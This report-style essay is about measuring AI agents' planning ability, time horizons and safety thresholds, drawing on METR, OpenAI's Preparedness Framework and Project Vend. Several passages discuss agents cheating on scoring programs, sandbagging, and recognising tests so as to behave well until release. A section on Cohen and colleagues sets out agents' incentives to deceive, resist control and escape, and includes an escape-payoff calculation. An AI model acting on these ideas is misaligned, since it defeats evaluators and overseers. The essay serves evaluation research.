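Counting runs in which the agent cheats as failures makes sense for a customer, who ends up without working software. But it may understate what the agent can do, because an agent that finds a shortcut doesn't have to attempt the real task. Dropping those runs is fair only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping them overstates its ability. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task avoids the choice, but takes more time and may create a new loophole.

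Cheating runs also make planning harder to measure. Working out how to fool the scoring program can take several well-chosen steps, so an agent that cheats may show some planning ability while failing to pursue the goal it was given. A single success rate can't record both.

### A constant rate of failure

An agent that succeeds half the time is of limited use to someone who can't check its work. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to higher levels of reliability. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. This is the compounding-error formula with minutes in place of steps, and it makes the horizon a half-life:

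P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a two-hour horizon would then complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, so it should always be about a third of the 50% horizon.

According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical paper, Ord's model explains the data in METR's original paper well. But METR's paper reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model implies a factor of 3.1. The mismatch was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

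Opus 4.5 failed short tasks far more often than a constant failure rate per minute of human working time would predict from its results on long ones. Ord's model would have predicted a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes from Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

Ord has since dropped the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes that the rate of failure systematically falls during a task. A common way to describe this adds one number, the shape κ:

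P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The failure rate is constant when κ = 1 and falls when κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis by Hamilton that found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The ratios in METR's original paper correspond to κ between 0.63 and 0.82, and the Opus 4.5 figures correspond to about 0.48. The table applies both versions to a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

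| | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 4 minutes | Under 3 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Success on a 19-hour task | 6% | 26% |

The three-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. But two curves with the same 50% horizon can give very different predictions for both very reliable work and very long work, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to either.

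The 27-minute figure may also exaggerate the problem. METR takes the 80% horizon from the fitted curve, so a few successes on hard tasks could have lowered it, as they did for agent B. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. In that range, a small change in an agent's success rate can therefore correspond to a large change in task length.

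Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, an 80% horizon of 4 hours, from which Ord's constant-rate model predicts a 50% horizon of about 12.4 hours. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on the same day as the warning about values above 16 hours, which suggests that its estimate was above 16. If so, the constant-rate prediction was too low, as it was for Opus 4.5, though perhaps by much less.

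If a working week means 40 hours, Ord's original model predicts an 80% horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The ratios in METR's first paper would put it at 7 to 10 hours, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 would put it at less than 4 hours. So an agent that can complete a week's work half the time may be 80% reliable on tasks that take a day and a half, or only on tasks that take half a day.

### Falling failure rates and differences between tasks

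*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that differences between tasks can also produce a falling failure rate, so a horizon curve can't support the explanation that less can go wrong once an agent has understood the code and chosen an approach.

Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of eight hours on the half of the tasks that suit it and 30 minutes on the other half. The agent doesn't become more reliable as it works on a task. Across all the tasks, however, its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 91 minutes, 4.5 times as long, which is within the range METR found. The failure rate appears to fall because almost all of the agent's successes on long tasks come from the half that suits it.

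In METR's results, GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had an even chance of success, it would have succeeded in all six on only about one task in 64.

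How an operator should run an agent depends on which explanation is correct. If agents improve as they work, restarting one every morning wastes what it gained the day before. If tasks differ, restarting does little harm, but retrying a task that the agent always fails is of little use, and the operator should choose tasks more carefully. Both explanations may be true to some degree. The paper argues that repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them, which would require evaluators to look at individual tasks as well as the fitted curve.

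### Witkin's objections

These calculations depend on the tasks and the human times, and Witkin thinks METR got both wrong. His criticisms of the tasks mostly come from METR itself. A program scores every task, few tasks involve scarce resources, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment seldom changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks for such "messiness", and no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

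The 30% figure is out of date, since those models are from March 2025 or earlier, but the objection still applies. The missing features are almost the same ones that make a simulated business hard to run. METR accepts that its agents did worse on messier tasks. It also reports that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do the scoring.

Witkin's second complaint about the tasks is that models may have seen some of them in training. He identified 35 of the 46 task families in the main part of the original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. A model that has memorised a solution can do a long task without the ability the task is meant to measure. METR's figures don't show how often this happened.

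Witkin's harshest criticism is of the human completion times. METR recruited the testers for that part of the suite mainly through its employees' professional networks, and it based its horizon estimates on 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task. Witkin says nobody can generalise from so few people to software engineers at large.

However, METR needs a consistent measure of task length, not the time an average engineer would take. It describes its testers as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. With three people per task, the time for any one task is very uncertain, but chance errors partly cancel over 97 tasks.

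A bias that affects all the testers wouldn't cancel out, and Witkin found a plausible one in their pay. METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. It also paid a bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest. If the rate is $100 an hour and the average time is two hours, the bonus for the fastest tester is $200, by Witkin's description. Someone who finishes in 90 minutes instead of three hours gives up $150 in wages for a chance at that bonus. If three testers have equal chances, the chance is worth about $67, which is less than the lost wages. Professional pride may still have kept the testers from slowing down on purpose.

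METR also says its times are probably too long, but for a different reason. The testers lacked the background that a regular employee would bring to each task, so METR compares them with new hires or freelancers. If all the times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the doubling time stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the bias were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is possible, because hourly pay gives people more room to linger on a long task.

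In January, METR (2026) re-estimated models with the enlarged suite but kept the old estimates for the earliest ones. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, so the long-run trend didn't depend on the original selection of tasks. The open-ended tasks in the November update partly address Witkin's criticism that the tasks are unrealistic, and the models' poor results on judgment suggest that Witkin was right to raise it. Naam goes further and puts the 80% horizon on real research work at only nine minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI.

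### Long tasks and lookahead

Even perfectly accurate human times would measure only how long a task takes, and a long task may require little planning. METR's typical long task, even with bundles of separate pieces excluded, is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. The steps depend on one another, but the programmer discovers them one at a time and has little reason to choose the first with the tenth in mind. The programmer needs patience, a record of what has failed and the ability to recover from a wrong guess.

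A short task can require more lookahead than a long one. For example, a practised person can solve the 8-puzzle in minutes, but only by planning beyond moves that displace tiles already in place.

Human time also includes work that a model can skip. METR notes that agents are quick partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go. If a person spends three hours of a four-hour task reading documentation that the model already knows, the task still counts as four hours, even though the model skips most of that work. A longer horizon may therefore reflect broader knowledge.

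Other abilities seem to have improved as horizons grew. In its original paper, METR compared transcripts of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a later model, which was much better at using tools and adapting to its mistakes. The older model tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to go looking for information, a weakness they shared with the Civilization players. Though a rising horizon is weaker evidence of lookahead, it is therefore fairly good evidence for the second premise, that a model can carry work through many steps, as long as it gets feedback when something is wrong.

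A developer could lengthen a model's measured horizon without improving its planning. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only six tasks lasting between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and that METR had published descriptions of its tasks. Training a model on such contests could have raised its score in the range where the curve had the fewest data points. Larger suites make this harder, but whenever evaluators extend a suite to longer tasks, they start with only a few at the longest lengths.

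## How thresholds on planning scores are chosen

Before a developer can use a planning score, such as a coverage of 245 tasks or a horizon of a working week, to decide whether to release a model, someone has to decide which score is high enough to matter. They should preferably do this before the results come in.

### Pass marks, capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The word "threshold" can mean three things. A pass mark is a score on a particular test, such as completing 80% of the simulated attacks on a practice network. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended company without human direction, at which a developer or regulator requires some action. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a cap on how many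 percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

A model may pass a planning test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, for example if it saw the practice network in training. It may also have the ability but pose little risk if its operator gives it no internet access.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

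Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. An invented example shows how the first step works and why it is hard. Suppose a regulator accepts one additional billion-dollar cyberattack per century, or 0.01 a year. It estimates that 50 criminal groups would each try such an attack once a year with the help of an AI agent, and that ordinary defences would stop 99 of every 100 attacks the agent could otherwise complete. If the agent completes a share s of its attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is

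50 × s × 0.01 = 0.5s per year

which stays within the limit only if s is at most 2%. If there are really 500 such groups, the limit falls to 0.2%. An error in a guess about criminals therefore moves the capability threshold by the same factor as an equally large error about the model.

Even so, writing the calculation down makes the guess visible, so someone with better information about criminals can correct it. Koessler and colleagues also argue that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its newest model poses. They concede that the company could instead produce an artificially low risk estimate.

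### From a proxy task to a dangerous ability

Evaluators can't ask a model to attack a real power station, so they use safer tasks that require the same ability, called proxy tasks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes how to derive such a task from a danger. The evaluator first identifies the decision that depends on the result, then the ways harm could occur, then the abilities that would make the critical difference, and finally the level at which each ability becomes dangerous.

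In one example, an official has to decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers sabotage the infrastructure they work on. These developers can already program and know their employer's systems, so testing the AI system for those skills would reveal little. But they lack the ability to move from one computer to another inside the network while running malicious code. One possible threshold is the ability to do this with a high probability of evading standard security software.

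Gekker and colleagues want a capability threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure, to correspond closely to the harm, and to be clear enough that experts looking at the results can agree on whether the model has reached it. General planning scores do badly on correspondence to harm. Blocksworld coverage is easy to measure and nobody disputes the result, but no one has worked out what level of coverage corresponds to the ability to sabotage a power station.

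OpenAI applies a similar procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs when its models need extra safeguards. OpenAI sets pass marks, called "indicative thresholds", in advance for automated tests of proxy tasks. A model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence and can order a "deep dive", such as an outside evaluation or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the committee's recommendations.

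This leaves more room for judgement than Gekker and colleagues recommend, since they want people to argue about a threshold before the test. Judgement is useful when the test turns out to be faulty, as when Natural Plan's answer key rejected correct trips, but it also lets a company explain away an inconvenient result.

### How large the safety buffer should be

A developer that waits until a model reaches the dangerous level has no time to prepare. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It also treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound, because better harnesses keep appearing.

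A developer can calculate a buffer from how long its safeguards take to build and how fast agents are improving. Suppose that agents become dangerous at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on cyberattack tasks, the safeguards take six months to build, and a better harness could lengthen the horizon by half. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, they grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months, or 4.8 with the better harness. The developer should therefore start building the safeguards when its agents reach a horizon of about 8 hours. With the 207-day doubling time in METR's original paper, it could wait until about 14 hours.

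Even the larger buffer doesn't allow for measurement error. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, 5.5 times as high. An error that large would use up the whole buffer before the model improved at all.

### What to compare a score with

The simplest pass mark is a fixed percentage, but its meaning depends on the mix of tasks. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the evaluator adds 100 very easy ones that the model also solves, its score rises to 80% even though its ability has not changed.

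A threshold based on human performance is easier to interpret, provided the evaluator specifies which humans, with which tools and how much time. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI research is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. For harmful abilities, though, a threshold set at expert performance may be too high, because a mediocre attacker that anyone can rent by the hour could do more damage than one excellent attacker.

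A simple program's score is a useful minimum threshold, because a model that can't beat a fixed set of rules hasn't shown that its planning adds anything. In safety work, the equivalent is what people can already do without the model. For example, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice more help towards creating a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 did.

Evaluators often don't know the best possible score, which they would need to measure how much a model could still improve. A search program can find the shortest plan in a small Blocksworld task, but evaluators have to estimate the maximum for a simulated business. Andon Labs, for example, estimated a maximum of $63,000 for its vending machine.

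Claude Fable 5's three runs of the simulated software company in CEO-Bench show how much the choice matters:

| Pass mark | Claude Fable 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best run ends above the $1 million starting balance | $12.63 million | Pass |
| Best run reaches 80% of the rule-based program's balance | 80.1% | Pass |
| Best run beats the rule-based program | $12.63 million against $15.76 million | Fail |
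| At least 80% of runs avoid bankruptcy | 2 of 3 runs | Fail |

An investor would probably care most about bankruptcy, while someone worried about the most the model could do would look at its best run.

Commercial use and misuse also require different levels of reliability. A haulage firm can't use a dispatcher that fails one week in five, so it may require 99% reliability, whereas a criminal can try again after a failure. An agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks in all six runs, and a failed attack can also alert the victim. Still, an 80% pass mark taken from commercial software would be far too high for many kinds of misuse.

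A danger evaluation should also use the strongest set-up an attacker could assemble. OpenAI tests with the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. By that standard, the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is the relevant one.

### Eight successes in ten runs

Suppose the pass mark is 80% and an agent completes its task in eight of ten runs. It appears to have just passed, but ten runs are too few to tell. A common way of expressing the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

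( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. If an evaluator calculated such intervals for many experiments, about 95% of them would contain the true success rate. The agent may therefore succeed anywhere from about half the time to almost always.

| Result | 95% interval |
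|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 32 of 40 | 65% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 16 of 16 | 81% to 100% |

Ten successes in ten runs are not enough to show that an agent's true success rate is above 80%; that would take 16 out of 16. If the threshold is eight successes in ten runs, an agent with a true rate of 60% passes about 17% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of exactly 80% fails about 32% of the time.

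Showing that an agent is not dangerous takes at least as many runs. An agent that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 28%. To bring that upper limit below the 2% in the cyberattack example, it would have to fail 189 times in a row. At the price of a Vending-Bench run with GPT-6 Astra, 189 runs would cost about $153,000. A large developer could afford that, but it pays for testing only one task, and the upper limit would not apply to any other.

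### Missed dangers and false alarms

When a result is uncertain, the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. According to Gekker and colleagues, a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a harmful release, while one that is too strict restricts a useful model and may not be believed when a real danger appears.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmless, with a 50% success rate on a proxy task, or dangerous, with an 80% success rate. The developer runs the task ten times and adds safeguards if the number of successes reaches a chosen threshold. Adding safeguards to a harmless model wastes $10 million. The last two columns give the average cost of mistakes per model, first if leaving a dangerous model without safeguards costs $10 million and then if it costs $100 million.

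| Add safeguards at | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm on a harmless one | Average cost, miss costs $10 million | Average cost, miss costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successes | 0.1% | 83% | $4.1 million | $4.2 million |
| 5 successes | 0.6% | 62% | $3.1 million | $3.4 million |
| 6 successes | 3% | 38% | $2.0 million | $3.5 million |
| 7 successes | 12% | 17% | $1.5 million | $6.9 million |
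| 8 successes | 32% | 5% | $1.9 million | $16.4 million |

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as needlessly restricting a harmless one, the best threshold is seven successes. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad, the best threshold drops to five, and the developer accepts needlessly restricting 62% of the harmless models. A threshold of eight, the dangerous model's typical score, is too high in both cases.

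In general, the developer should act when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If missing a dangerous model costs $200 billion and a false alarm still costs $10 million, the developer should add safeguards once the chance that the model is dangerous reaches about one in 20,000. In this example, a model that fails all ten runs still has about a one in 9,500 chance of being dangerous, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the test result.

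That conclusion depends on assuming that half of all models are dangerous. If the developer had good reason to put the figure at one in 1,000, the threshold would return to five successes. But when the possible loss is this large, a short test adds little to what the developer already believed.

### Planning in the current rules

OpenAI's framework has a category for long planning, called Long-range Autonomy. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a serious threat such as a cyberattack, including deceiving people when the attack requires it. OpenAI does not specify a score, number of steps or length of time for the category.

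Long-range Autonomy is also only a "Research Category", meaning OpenAI studies the ability but has not set a capability threshold for it. It sets thresholds only for three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An earlier version of the framework grouped self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and a model's ability to copy itself and survive under Model Autonomy. OpenAI promoted only self-improvement to a Tracked Category, saying its threat models for the other two were not mature enough.

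Planning still affects OpenAI's decisions indirectly. When a model reaches the "High" or "Critical" level in a Tracked Category, the entry for Long-range Autonomy requires a report on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative. Such a report can argue that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. A low score on planning tests could therefore serve as evidence of safety, if the assumptions behind that inference hold. OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, as a separate concern. Where it can't overcome sandbagging, it assumes a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

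The Critical threshold for cybersecurity also describes planning. A model can meet it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI says a suitably equipped Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. The designation is a judgement about an ability described in words, not a score on a planning test.

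These rules may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. False alarms that trigger such monitoring could therefore be expensive.

Other developers make decisions this way. According to the think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both tie deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds that evaluations inform. The EU AI Act sets a numerical threshold on training compute rather than planning. As Koessler and colleagues explain, it classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk. They consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly as a first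 filter because a developer knows it early. It can't show which of two models trained with the same amount of compute plans better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different metric for the whole industry, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. Developers would set successive limits using perplexity together with other evaluations, and the first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor the model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

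A developer can measure perplexity on any language model, but it is a poor guide to planning. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains probably explain much of the improvement in formal planning between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Outsiders also can't check the perplexity values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

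### The argument that no score is enough

Some researchers think that for sufficiently advanced planners, no pass mark could be safe. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a paper in *Science*, propose that developers should not be allowed to build them at all. The proposal covers long-term planning agents. As the host of a podcast by the Center for AI Policy read out the definition to Cohen, such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The argument has five steps:

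1. An agent that maximises its reward over a long time has an incentive to remove humans from control if they might withhold the reward. Other long-term planning agents have similar incentives to deceive people and resist control.
2. A sufficiently capable agent could act on that incentive if it had the opportunity.
3. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal the danger in such an agent.
4. Nobody knows how to build one that would decline the opportunity.
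5. Developers should therefore not build such agents, and governments should strictly control the resources needed to do so.

The first step is an argument about incentives that depends on the agent's design. Cohen himself has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it would gain nothing by seizing power outside. He also accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but the concern is that nobody knows how to recognise or build them.

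In the same interview, recorded in September 2024, Cohen called language models only weak reinforcement learners because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks, so his description is less accurate now and his concern is more relevant to language models.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about testing. To find out whether an agent would escape, an evaluator has to give it an opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it and cause a disaster during the test. If it is fake, an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until it is released. Cohen argues that years of successful tests on weaker agents wouldn't help, because the method would fail once agents learned to recognise the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*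 (2025) describes an early instance, in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided against misbehaving.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical study, offers a partial answer. An evaluator may not need to convince the agent that a test is real, as long as the agent can't tell which tasks are tests. Suppose that nine tasks in ten are tests, and that an agent gains G by escaping in the real world and loses L if a test exposes it. Trying to escape is worthwhile only if

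0.1 × G > 0.9 × L

or if G is more than nine times L. An agent that values escape less than that will behave well everywhere. One that values it more will try, and nine times out of ten the attempt will take place in a test, where the evaluator can see it.

This weakens the claim that tests are useless, but it doesn't remove the danger. In the remaining tenth of cases, the agent tries to escape in the real world, and the result may be irreversible. The calculation also fails if the agent can tell tests from real tasks, for example because a simulation lacks some real-world details. So Cohen and colleagues are probably right that a clean result can't prove a very capable agent safe. Their argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore bad results, because an escape attempt during a test gives evaluators important information about the agent.

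The proposed ban also needs a threshold, because it applies only to "sufficiently capable" agents and someone has to define that term. A conventional planner such as Scorpion Maidu arguably fits the definition of a long-term planning agent, and it falls outside the ban only because it can't escape control. Cohen suggests a list of dangerous abilities, with estimates of the computing power and training needed to produce them. When the interviewer asked for a figure, Cohen mentioned "10 to the 20 something" operations and then perhaps "10 to the 30 something", which could be billions of times higher.

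Under the proposal, evaluators would only have to estimate whether an agent could escape, not show that it wouldn't. This is easier, although an agent that hid its abilities could still mislead them. Governments could also monitor the hardware without relying on any test, and Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. The ban would catch harmless agents as well, which Cohen accepts but thinks better research could reduce. By the formula above, the ban is still justified if the harm is extinction and the probability isn't negligible, so critics mostly have to dispute the probability or show that a less restrictive measure would work.

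### Limits on autonomy and agency

Regulators could restrict how a system operates instead of how capable it is. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (Osogami, 2025) proposes rules based on how much an agent does on its own. One simple version would cap the number of actions an agent may take before a person must approve the next one. The operator can enforce this cap in the harness, and it works even if the model's test results are wrong.

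The number of actions is only a rough guide to danger. The haulage firm's agent might check 1,000 traffic reports harmlessly and then empty the bank account in a single transfer. A developer could also evade the limit by packing many actions into one program, or by dividing a long task among several agents that each stay below it. Approval helps only if the person understands what they are approving, and someone who has to confirm every twentieth action will soon stop reading the requests. A separate limit on irreversible actions would address the bank transfer, but someone would have to decide which actions are irreversible.

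*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency itself, which it treats as separate from intelligence, much as this report separates goal pursuit from skill. A highly capable system that readily stops when asked could therefore pass where a less capable one that persists against instructions would fail. Developers could also keep improving their models' abilities, which a ban on capable planners would not allow.

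An agent that can recognise a test of agency can appear compliant during it, unless the evaluator measures something inside the model that the agent can't easily control. A low agency score also offers no protection against a criminal who uses the harness to supply the goal and the persistence.

A single measure of agency may also combine properties that regulators need to separate. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, a proposal published in *Nature* in August 2026, describes agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A chess engine would presumably score very high on efficacy but very low on generality, so its high efficacy is not a reason to ban it. A regulator using these profiles would need to set a threshold that covers all four dimensions, though, and decide whether low autonomy makes up for high generality when the operator can change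 the autonomy with a setting.

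## Whether test scores carry over to real work

A pass mark or capability threshold is useful only if models that score higher on the test also perform better, or cause more harm, outside it. The third premise is the stronger claim that a system can also do in the world what it does under test conditions.

### What a proper study would need

Psychologists judge a test by how well it measures the intended ability (construct validity) and how well its scores predict performance elsewhere (predictive validity).

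A test can predict real-world performance without measuring planning. A model's release date measures no ability, but it would forecast performance in most jobs fairly well, because newer models are better at nearly everything. A planning benchmark might forecast well for the same reason. Conversely, a test could measure planning accurately and still be a poor predictor of a haulage firm's profit, if that profit depends mostly on how hard the agent bargains over fuel.

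To test whether a planning benchmark predicts real results, a researcher would need many systems released at about the same time, scores fixed before any of them starts work, and a measure of success that doesn't come from the developer or another benchmark. For example, 30 similar haulage firms could each use a different agent, assigned at random, to handle dispatching, and an accountant who didn't know the scores could calculate each firm's profit after a year. The scores should be fixed first because benchmarks change, as CEO-Bench did, and a researcher could otherwise pick the version that supported the conclusion they wanted.

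The evidence on long-running agents comes mostly from single businesses and from companies' own records, which don't yield a correlation of this kind. Even a proper study could miss a real link, because luck affects both the scores and the profits. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

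A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Reliability is the share of the variation between systems that reflects real differences and not luck. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the test has a reliability of 0.6, and one year's profit at one firm has a reliability of only 0.3, since a single lost customer can decide it. The researcher would then see

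0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.34

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If a true correlation of 0.8 were observed as 0.34, that share would appear to be about 12% instead of 64%. The researcher would also need about 66 systems for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.34, compared with about ten for 0.8. Placing each agent in five firms and averaging the profits would raise the reliability of the profit measure to 0.68 and the observed correlation to 0.51.

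The formula can't fix a bad benchmark, though. Anyone can blame noise for a low correlation, but repeated measurements are needed to determine how much noise there was.

### Errands in a real street

Neuropsychologists met the same problem with people. *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients with injuries to the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two did well on a range of tests designed to detect this kind of damage.

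The researchers then sent the patients to a shopping street with a list of simple errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, finding out a few facts and being in a certain place at a certain time. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little as possible. The patients did much worse than healthy people. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations, and concluded that the patients had trouble returning to an earlier intention when nothing around them prompted it.

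In most standard tests, the examiner provides those prompts by presenting one task at a time and saying when to start. A harness can do the same for an AI agent. The agents in the Civilization study neglected their own advice to check on their rivals. Their behavior looks similar, but the cause may be different.

Three patients are too few to show how common the problem is. *The Ecological Validity of Neuropsychological Tests* (Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe, 2003) reviewed the wider research and found that many tests predict everyday functioning moderately well, and best when the outcome involves the same skill as the test. A review by Toplak, West and Stanovich (2013) found a weaker relationship, with a median correlation of 0.19 between tests of planning and self-control and questionnaires about everyday behaviour. Noise alone is unlikely to explain such a low correlation. Even if both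 measures had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for noise would raise it to just 0.38.

### The office shop

The closest to a matched comparison for AI agents comes from Andon Labs, which built the Vending-Bench simulation and then put agents in charge of real businesses. In spring 2025, it and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for several weeks. The shop, known as Project Vend, was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon's staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

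Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sent customers to a payment account that didn't exist and gave discount codes to almost anyone who pressed for one. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. The steepest loss came from a large order of metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid.

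Few of these failures resemble the forgotten orders that ruined early runs of the simulation. The simulation left out a large part of what made the real job difficult. Its agent bargains mostly with suppliers, but in the office customers could argue too, and many enjoyed doing so.

By December 2025, the shop was doing much better, and weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes what had changed since the first phase:

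- Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, had replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- The agent had a customer database, a web browser, a display of what it had paid for each item and a way to collect payment before ordering.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them.
- A second agent acted as its manager, and a third designed merchandise.
- The business had added machines in San Francisco, New York and London.
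- Customers had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks among the most effective changes, but it doubts that the manager helped, since the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

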